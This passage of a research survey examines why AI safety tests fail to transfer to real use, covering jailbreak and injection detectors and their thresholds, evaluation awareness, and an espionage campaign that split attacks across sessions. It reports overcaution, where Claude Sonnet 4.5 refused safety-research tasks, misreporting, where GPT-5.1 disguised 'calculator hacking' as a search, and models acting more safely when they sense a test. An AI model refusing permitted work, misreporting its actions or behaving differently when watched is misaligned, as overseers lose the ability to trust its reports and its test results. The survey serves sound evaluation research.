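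Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false alarm rate close to 5%, but the detectors then missed many attacks they had caught only because the old thresholds were too low. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors that read internal signals had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any model.

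A detector with a high AUC can still miss almost every attack at a low false-positive rate. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of them at a 5% false-positive limit. If every attack scores above 92% of legitimate prompts but below the top 5%, the AUC is between 0.92 and 0.95 and the detector catches nothing at that limit. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the same kind of attack from 11.4% to 100%.

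Developers can update MTK after it misses an attack by adding examples of that attack to the stored prompts. On Llama-3, this raised detection of the optimised strings from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, that average fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the optimised strings also fell. Developers who update a detector after a failure therefore have to retest it on everything else.

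*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a milder case in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector could tell triggered inputs from clean ones in all four kinds of text tested, but a threshold that suited one kind could be badly wrong for another. A better threshold wouldn't have been enough for the detector that Sheta and colleagues tested, because its scores separated attacks from real conversations much less well.

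### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A detector can also do well in a test by learning to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Researchers often combine several public datasets, shuffle the prompts and set some aside for testing, so the training and test data contain prompts from the same datasets. If all the legitimate prompts in one dataset are company emails, a detector can learn to treat anything formatted like those emails as harmless. It will classify those emails correctly in the test, but it may miss a malicious email in the same format.

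Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing to find out how much this matters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.

2. Train the detector on all the others.

3. Test it on the dataset set aside.

4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, then combine the results.

Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and merged two similar ones for this test. A simple classifier that used the internal signals of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same sources, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. For three other models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

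The loss was very uneven:

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on other prompts from it | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (legitimate company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and legitimate prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and legitimate prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

At these rates, false alarms per 10,000 Enron emails would rise from about 80 to 1,740. The comparison is inexact because the two columns come from different samples of each dataset.

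The datasets were easy to recognise. Fomin's classifier for naming a prompt's source was right 89.1% of the time, even with only the raw signals that the detector used. In 11 of the datasets, the prompts were either all attacks or all legitimate, so recognising the source was enough to get the answer right. But Fomin also found a 12.5-point accuracy gap across five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so the one-sided datasets can't be the only reason.

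This doesn't prove that the detector relied on such shortcuts. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to work only because of particular datasets, but removing them lowered the AUC by just 0.1 points, apparently because the detector could rely on other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the best examples of a kind of attack, in which case the detector fails because the attack is new to it. The combined AUC could exaggerate the loss too, since it compares scores from 17 separately trained detectors, some of which may give higher scores overall.

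Fomin tried seven remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and training the detector to ignore the source. The most successful raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the signals that best identified the source lowered overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose 21.4 points on a dataset of malicious emails but fell 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks hidden in tool responses. The signals that identify a source apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one also removes some of the other.

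The kettle shop could do the same by having three teams write attacks separately, then training its detector on two teams' attacks and testing it on the third's. The result would probably still be too optimistic if all three teams had followed the same instructions. Fomin similarly warns that datasets built with similar methods can make the drop in performance after release look smaller than it will be.

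### Guardrails on new prompts

Guardrails are detectors that companies publish for others to use. Their developers may have trained them on public attack prompts, which would make tests on those prompts too easy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

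These drops in accuracy are hard to compare because the public prompts included about 500 legitimate conversations, while nearly all the new prompts were attacks. A guardrail that never flagged anything would be right about 40% of the time on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, even though it would catch no attacks in either set. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8% mostly for this reason, since Young's figures imply that it caught between a fifth and a quarter of the attacks in both sets.

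The mixture can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because Qwen3Guard seems to have caught about 90% of the public attacks but only about a third of the new ones. These estimates are rough, partly because Young's breakdown of the prompts by source adds up to 1,545 instead of the stated 1,445.

Young suspects that Qwen3Guard saw public test prompts during training but acknowledges that this is unproven. The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones. Many disguise a harmful request as a business or research matter, and Young chose disguises that seemed likely to work. Testing new prompts in the old style would show how much familiarity helps, and adding a business disguise to published prompts would show how much the disguise matters. The new prompts are themselves authored attacks, each a single message, so 33.8% isn't an estimate of how Qwen3Guard would do against real users.

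Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified only half of the harmful prompts and two thirds of the legitimate ones correctly, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Its small drop is therefore no reason to prefer it. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

### Attacks that change over time

A detector can also become outdated. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of a ten-month stream of prompts from 2023 and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

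The legitimate prompts in this stream came from WildChat, but the researchers reconstructed about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreaks. About half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, which a beginner might choose, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might prefer. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each.

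How fast the attacks change in this stream depends partly on assumptions about how votes translate into use. The 3,000 jailbreaks also come from only 76 texts, so each text appears about 40 times on average, with different requests attached. Real attackers may reuse texts more or less often than this.

Piet and colleagues largely prevented the decline by retraining the detector every week on its own labels. People label the prompts from the first month. Each week after that, the detector labels the new prompts, and the developer trains a new version on everything collected so far, treating the detector's labels as correct. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, this method caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, as many as weekly retraining with human labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

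Self-training works as long as new attacks look enough like old ones for the current detector to label them correctly. If the detector misses a new kind of attack, it labels those prompts legitimate, and the next version learns to make the same mistake. The repeated texts in the stream may have made this problem look smaller than it would be in real traffic.

The method was also sensitive to how the researchers set it up. When they used one week of human labels instead of a month, retrained monthly and limited false alarms to 0.3%, the self-trained detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% without retraining. Monthly retraining with human labels caught 99.8%. To save computing, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, but this did slightly worse than not retraining.

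For completely new attacks, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does instead of what it looks like:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the chatbot's reply was harmful. If it wasn't, the process stops.

2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a reusable jailbreak.

3. The system combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.

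4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the stream's jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies. The self-trained detector did better on the stream as a whole, but active monitoring caught far more of the successful attacks from two automated methods that weren't in the stream (79% and 51%, compared with 14% and 10%).

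Active monitoring can't detect an attack that works for only one request. For example, the kettle customer's mixture of a leak, a refund and a discount wouldn't help anyone get instructions for a weapon. The study also left out multi-turn attacks, which may change at a different pace from single-turn ones.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes monitoring the stream of attacks as a whole. Its method compares the internal signals from incoming prompts with those from known attack sources, and alerts the developer when the mix has changed enough to need a new threshold or new examples. It doesn't determine whether an individual prompt is a successful jailbreak, so the developer would use it alongside an ordinary detector.

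### When results did transfer

Classifiers trained on synthetic data can work well on text that people wrote. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal signals, to recognise conversations with serious possible consequences, such as those about medical treatment. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. The best probe had an average AUC of more than 0.95 on the data the researchers used to choose between designs, and people had written most of that data.

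The researchers had looked for shortcuts in the examples before training. GPT-4o's first examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it vary the tone, length, language and style. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial".

The test was easier than real use in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed cases that it rated as ambiguous. The people in these conversations had no reason to hide what was at stake, whereas an attacker usually hides the purpose of a request.

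The probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases in the final tests when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%. The best language model they tried as a detector caught 55%. The probe's ranking of conversations transferred well, but not well enough for such a strict limit on false alarms. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably. The synthetic examples remained useful even with 256 real ones, so a developer with a few real conversations has good reason to keep the synthetic ones too.

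*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in very long prompts. Training on long prompts was expensive, and probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage, so the researchers designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring parts.

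This solved the length problem, but the probes handled the other changes only when their training data was also varied. Passing uncertain cases to a language model made the system more accurate than either the probe or the language model alone, and the language model had to read fewer than 10% of the prompts. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the probe, so they succeeded mainly with changes in the data that nobody had designed to defeat the probe.

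The most practical condition for laboratory results to hold elsewhere is that developers set thresholds using legitimate conversations like those the system will receive, as Anthropic did with its newer classifiers. These conversations should also be recent and come from a similar product, since OpenAI's forecasts were more accurate when based on recent ChatGPT traffic than on WildChat.

Setting a strict threshold requires many such conversations. If the kettle shop is willing to flag only 0.1% of legitimate customers, the threshold would depend on the single highest score in a sample of 1,000 conversations, or the top ten scores in a sample of 10,000.

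Some of those ten could be real attacks. Piet and colleagues read 1,200 WildChat prompts that had produced harmful replies from a small model and found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.27% of all the WildChat prompts they used. At the same rate, the shop's 10,000 conversations would include about 27 attacks, enough to fill the top ten places. The shop would then set its threshold so high that the detector missed most of them. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring conversations and remove any attacks before choosing the threshold. Reading the top 50 would take about an hour.

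## Do models recognise authored conversations as tests?

Detectors can do well in a laboratory partly because they pick up the style of a test set, and the chatbot under test may pick up that style too. Suppose the kettle shop's suite puts the chatbot in charge of "Example Store", lists every unused discount code in its instructions and adds that nobody reads the logs. A customer then explains in implausibly perfect paragraphs why she needs a code. Any of these details could reveal that this is a test. If the chatbot then guards the codes more carefully than it would with a real customer, the suite will overstate how safe the codes are.

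Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and they measure it in several ways. They can ask the model whether a conversation is a test or real use. They can check whether it mentions unprompted that it could be in a test, often in the reasoning it writes before its answer. They can also check whether it behaves differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour distorts a test result, and that is the hardest of these to measure.

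### What OpenAI measured

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in traditional evaluations, real ChatGPT conversations and simulated deployments, which replay real conversations with a new final answer. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as a test or real use. Two monitors also checked the model's reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. The other looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody would supervise or grade the answer.

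| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment evaluations only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

The classifier relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. This is unsurprising, because the study's evaluations were tests for scheming, tests for cheating on tasks such as impossible coding problems, two coding benchmarks (SWE-Bench and MonorepoBench), the AIME mathematics competition and a set of OpenAI's own questions. None involved users trying to manipulate a chatbot. Researcher-written jailbreak conversations rarely look like exams, so a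 model might recognise far fewer than 98.9% of them as tests. It might also find other giveaways, but the study didn't test this.

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but in one group of evaluations fewer than one in 100 of its answers involved any spontaneous metagaming. The monitors judged that test awareness and metagaming affected the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments, though they could see only its written reasoning and actions.

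Many of the real conversations that the classifier mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Someone who tries to jailbreak a chatbot out of curiosity is also testing it, so the output "the user is testing me" may be correct even when no researcher is involved.

### Realistic settings and unusual tasks

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined whether four models acting as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also tried to find out what leads models to recognise a test. They distinguished recognition caused by the environment, such as fake-looking tool responses or an unnatural user, from recognition caused by the task. A request can be so unusual or high-stakes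 that a model could reasonably guess it is a test, however realistic the setting.

To separate the two, the researchers took records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model summarised the tasks, and the researchers recreated them in a simulation built on Petri, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the user and supplying the tools' responses. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

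The same simulation was less convincing when the task offered a chance to sabotage research. All the models judged these sessions more test-like than real ones, often because the situation was more sensitive. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models, similarly found that models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

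Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be valid when its tasks make the model suspect it is being tested, provided the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would probably suspect a test there too. If a real customer pastes in a well-known jailbreak and the chatbot refuses because it thinks it is being tested, the discount code is as safe as it was in the test suite. Recognition is a problem only when it comes from clues that authored attacks have and real ones lack, such as the name "Example Store". The details of the kettle customer's leaking kettle and late return contain few such clues.

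The case study also gives a small example of a model behaving in real use as it did in a recognisable test. In the test, the researchers found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also initially refused two requests for help with the institute's own work, one of which was to format descriptions of the test scenarios.

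### Making the tests more realistic

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri's simulated conversations harder to recognise as tests. In critique refinement, the model running the test drafts four versions of each message or tool response. A copy of the target model explains how to make each draft look more like real use, and the model running the test revises the drafts. After two rounds, the copy picks the most realistic version. The second method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in real use.

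The researchers then gave the target model a simulated conversation and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one about half the time. The coding figures come from a separate, smaller set of scenarios.

| Target model | Petri, general scenarios | With critique refinement | Petri, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
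| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even the improved conversations usually lost in comparisons with real ones. The tasks may be part of the reason, since a scenario in which an AI system could do serious harm will look unusual next to everyday chats from WildChat. But when Ahlqvist and colleagues began simulations with the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared them with the originals, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated environment was still recognisable. Souly and colleagues came much closer to 50%, but with older models and a different comparison.

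Models can also stop mentioning tests while remaining almost as good at recognising them. With a variant of critique refinement, Opus 4.7's score for stated awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but the share of comparisons won by the simulation rose only from 3% to 11%. A developer who checked only for stated awareness would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Making the tests more realistic also changed the results. The requests became less blunt and built up more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, although it had refused when the original tests made the harm obvious. The overall score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5.

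Sonnet 4.6's results could mean that it behaved well earlier because it recognised the tests. But a plausible request that builds up gradually is also better manipulation, so it could work better even on a model that knew nothing about tests. The revised conversations also strayed from the planned scenarios, especially with GPT-5.5. Researchers using the method to test resistance to manipulation would therefore need to check that the attacker still pursued the same goal by similar means.

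### A suspected test or a suspected jailbreak?

For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI used a language model to find statements about being tested in the answers of Beam, its open-weight model. These statements were about as common in most of its safety evaluations as in answers to WildChat prompts, but more common in the jailbreak evaluation. There, Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection AI thinks may help the model resist. Developers want models to notice jailbreaks in real use, so these remarks shouldn't count against the test.

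Souly and colleagues report figures with the same ambiguity, because their measure counts suspicions of a test together with suspicions of a social engineering attack, in which somebody deceives the model to get its help. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned at least one of these suspicions in 36.3% of cases, and the preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. They also looked at the two suspicions separately for Opus 4.5, which is more useful for studying manipulation.

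The distinction affects how developers should treat the flagged conversations. In a different set of evaluations, which check whether Beam undermines human control, Reflection AI excludes conversations in which the model seems aware of a test. Suppose the kettle shop did the same with 200 written attacks, 40 of which got a code. The monitor flagged 60 conversations, and the attack worked in only two of them. Excluding these 60 would raise the attack success rate from 20% to 27% (38 out of 140). If the chatbot had refused in the flagged conversations because it recognised a test, 27% might be closer to the rate in real use. If it had refused because it recognised a trick that real customers also use, excluding those conversations would discard evidence that the shop's defences work.

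### How much does recognition change refusals?

The most relevant figures for manipulation come from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026). Zhuang and Aranguri chose 55 harmful, jailbreak-style requests that most often led Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to mention a test, and collected 500 answers to each.

| What the model's reasoning mentions | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
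| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

If mentioning a test caused all of the extra refusals, it would have raised the overall refusal rate from about 35% to about 44%. A developer would then measure an attack success rate of 56% instead of 65%. That error is considerable, but much smaller than the gap between 34.7% and 79.8%, because most answers didn't mention a test. The effect could be smaller with requests that the researchers hadn't chosen for this purpose.

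Some of the extra refusals probably have other causes. An obviously harmful request could make the model more likely both to refuse and to mention a test. When each request counts equally, the refusal rate is 38.8% when the model doesn't mention a test and 73.6% when it mentions a safety test, which narrows the gap from 45 points to 35. The safety category also includes statements that the user is testing the model's resistance to manipulation, which would accurately describe many real jailbreakers.

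Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about tests into the model's reasoning. The type of sentence affected how often the model complied, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of the direction of the effect, so this experiment is hard to use as evidence.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test in which researchers suppressed an internal signal in Sonnet 4.5 associated with "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. It may have been behaving well before because it recognised tests. But suppressing a signal for suspicious content might also make a model easier to trick in real use.

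In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overlap in QwQ-32B, another open-weight model. They compared sentences that mentioned a test with other sentences in the same reasoning, and selected the 5,000 neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity differed most between the two. One of these neurons made the words "probe", "test" and "careful" more likely. When the researchers held all 5,000 at the level usual for the other sentences, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

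Refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in answers that wouldn't have mentioned a test. The loss of written statements about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of this fall. When the researchers repeated the experiment but preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, although the model still rarely mentioned tests. Counting the extra failures after suppressing awareness would therefore greatly overstate how much awareness had distorted the original result.

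The written statements may matter little compared with unspoken recognition. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues also measured an internal signal that distinguishes test-like text from text typical of real use. The signal weakened when they held the neurons steady, but they caution that this shows reduced recognition only if the signal measures recognition.

These studies give good reason to suspect that authored attacks overstate models' resistance to manipulation, but they don't establish by how much. The problem may grow as models change. Work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, summarised by Bharadwaj, found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

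### An experiment to separate the two explanations

The kettle shop could find out what its chatbot reacts to by adding signs of a test and signs of manipulation separately. It would write each attack in four versions, with the same goal and nearly the same words. The plain version names a believable shop. A second calls it "Example Store" and numbers the customer's messages like exam questions. In a third, the customer contradicts her own story by claiming to study at two different universities. The fourth has both changes. These hypothetical success rates show what the shop might find:

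| Chatbot | Plain | Signs of a test | Contradiction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to signs of a test | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Reacts only to signs of manipulation | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |

A real chatbot would probably react somewhat to both. The success rate could also rise when the shop adds signs of a test, if the chatbot assumes that codes from an imaginary shop are worthless.

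The shop would need to check that each change suggests only what it is meant to, because "Example Store" might also look like a scam. It could show the conversations to separate copies of the model and ask some whether the conversation was a test and others whether the customer was being deceptive.

The experiment also needs legitimate requests in the same four versions, such as one from a customer who has lost a code the shop sent her and gets the date wrong. These would expose a chatbot that refuses anything odd. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 99% of harmful requests disguised by an encoding. It may have recognised the harm or just refused anything encoded.

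The shop would need about 290 independent attacks in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 30% to 20%. It should also add the signs of a test to some recorded attacks by customers. The effect might show up there even if the authored attacks already look so artificial that another clue makes no difference.

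## Which failures do authored suites leave out?

Even if a chatbot treated authored attacks exactly like real ones, a suite could reveal only the failures that its attacks trigger and its judge recognises. A suite may misrepresent a failure mode (a distinct way in which a system goes wrong) because nobody wrote a test for it, because the test has too few or too many of the relevant attacks, or because nobody has thought of the failure.

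| Failure | Example at the kettle shop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Known but untested | The manager knows that some customers write in Tanglish, but none of the attacks do | Write the missing attacks |
| Tested in the wrong proportion | Only 1% of the attacks offer to drop a refund, compared with 10% of real attempts | Reweight the results or write more of these attacks |
| Unimagined | The chatbot changes the date of an order so that a late return falls within the thirty-day limit | Look for surprises in what the chatbot does |

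Known but untested failures are the easiest to deal with, and researchers often list them, as He and colleagues did for their fraud benchmark.

A developer can test for the right kind of failure and still misjudge how often it happens, because a new model can handle every request that earlier models failed on but fail on others. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real requests that earlier models handled badly. On the ones about non-violent crime, GPT-5.2 gave forbidden answers 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did. Williams and colleagues used results from three earlier models to convert such percentages into rates in ordinary traffic. They estimated 0.7 forbidden answers per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 11.4, only a little below GPT-5.2's 13.2.

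### Why a list of tactics can't reveal an unimagined failure

Suppose the kettle shop's suite covers 12 tactics. Writing 20,000 attacks instead of 200 would measure the chatbot's resistance to those tactics more precisely, and combining tactics might reveal weaknesses that no single one exposes. But the larger suite would still leave out all other tactics, except any included by accident.

An automated attacker that revises its messages after each refusal may come up with something its designers never considered. But an authored suite also depends on a list of what the judge should count as a failure. If the chatbot refuses to give out a code but changes the date of an order, a judge looking only for codes will record a successful defence, even though the suite triggered a failure.

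Active monitoring tests what a suspicious prompt does instead of what it looks like, so it doesn't need a list of tactics, but it still needs a moderation tool to recognise harmful replies. A person who reads the conversations without a checklist is more likely to notice a changed date.

Suites can also be built on the same unstated assumptions, for example that an attack fits into one conversation. Several incidents and trials outside the laboratory have contradicted such assumptions.

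### A spying campaign spread over many sessions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

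The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, according to the full report. In Anthropic's shorter announcement, they instead told Claude that it worked for such a firm. Authored attacks had already used false professional pretexts like these.

Many suites would have been less able to capture how the group divided the work. Its software split each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The software, not Claude, kept track of the whole attack, combined the results from many sessions and chose the next requests. This breaks the assumption that an attack happens in one conversation, and a judge reading one session at a time could reasonably approve every one.

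The kettle shop would have a similar problem if four people each asked an innocent question about how its discount codes work, then combined the answers to guess a valid code. To test for this, researchers would have to write whole campaigns and let the judge see every session. They would also have to decide what the chatbot should have done, because a model that refused every task in the GTG-1002 campaign would probably refuse much honest security work too. The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, so monitoring patterns across sessions may work better than expecting the model to refuse each request.

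Anthropic's account is evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how often they succeed, because Anthropic didn't report how many similar groups tried and failed. Claude also made mistakes that a careless judge could count as successes for the attackers, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic published more cases in September 2026, in another misuse report that names dozens of groups.

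### Long conversations with people in distress

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

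Short conversations are not enough for a test, but the Red Queen attacks, for example, stop after five turns. Using recorded conversations doesn't automatically solve the problem, because few of those in WildChat go beyond ten exchanges.

OpenAI's example also doesn't fit the assumption that the user is hostile. The person in it isn't trying to get around a rule, so a suite made up only of manipulation attempts would leave this case out, however long its conversations were. A detector trained to spot manipulation might not flag anything the person writes.

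Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with five replies would have about a 0.5% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a conversation with 200 replies about an 18% chance. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, which would raise the chance per reply. Testers who want to measure this degradation should compare the failure rate at the fifth reply with the rate at the two-hundredth, because the rate per conversation rises with length even without degradation.

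OpenAI gave no figures for how quickly the safeguards weaken. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's later claim that an updated model is over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further changes to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge gradually. Once a developer knows about a failure like this, it can write tests for it, but the length of those tests is still limited by what the test writers think to try.

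### A shopkeeper that gave away its stock

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. The model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

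The model running this shop would have scored well on a suite limited to dangerous subjects. But employees talked it into handing out many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

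An attack can succeed without producing anything on a forbidden topic. Discounts are an acceptable subject for a shopkeeper, and the model's discounts were a failure because it had been instructed to make a profit. Some authored tests can catch this kind of failure, such as those by He et al., which check whether an agent made an unauthorised payment, whatever the conversation was about.

In a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had newer models, better tools and a second AI agent acting as chief executive. It became much better at ordinary business. After the chief executive arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the amount of store credit. A test that counted only discounts would have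 shown a big improvement, even though customers were getting more money through refunds and store credit.

Both agents were also ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few people listing forbidden topics for a snack shop would have included onion contracts.

The customers knew they were dealing with an experiment, and many were toying with it, so the trial can't show how often ordinary shoppers would try the same things. It is better evidence of which failures are possible. Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from the models' training to be helpful, which also made the models good at serving honest customers.

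### Calculator hacking

The clearest case of a failure that test writers did not imagine involves no attacker. GPT-5.1, in use from November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The kettle shop's chatbot would be doing something similar if it used the browser to add up the price of three kettles, then told the customer it had looked up the total.

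OpenAI now tracks this behaviour, which it calls calculator hacking, but didn't include it in earlier lists of misbehaviour. A suite of manipulation attempts would have been a poor way to find it, because the user might ask an innocent question and get a correct answer, and a judge looking for forbidden material would see nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues later checked whether they could have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of the model and found that it would have revealed the behaviour. This is a good argument for examining a model's ordinary answers without a fixed list of failures. But it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI already knew about it when the team did the check.

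Knowing about the behaviour didn't make it easy to forecast. These are the rates per 100,000 answers:

| | Calculator hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, measured | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, measured | 35.2 |

The rate was forecast to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast, mostly because of the flaws in the replay. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

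The same error could also hide a new failure completely. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, a replay of 100,000 answers would have contained 35 examples at the real rate but only about two at the forecast rate, few enough that an audit could easily overlook them.

Williams and colleagues specified in advance how common a new misbehaviour would have to be for them to expect to find it. They planned to audit about 700,000 answers from GPT-5.4 in real use and assumed they would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 answers would occur about 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

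The audit of GPT-5.4 found nothing new. That is reassuring about fairly common misbehaviour if the audit is as sensitive as assumed, but finding calculator hacking in retrospect is limited evidence of that sensitivity.

### Estimating the chance of a new tactic

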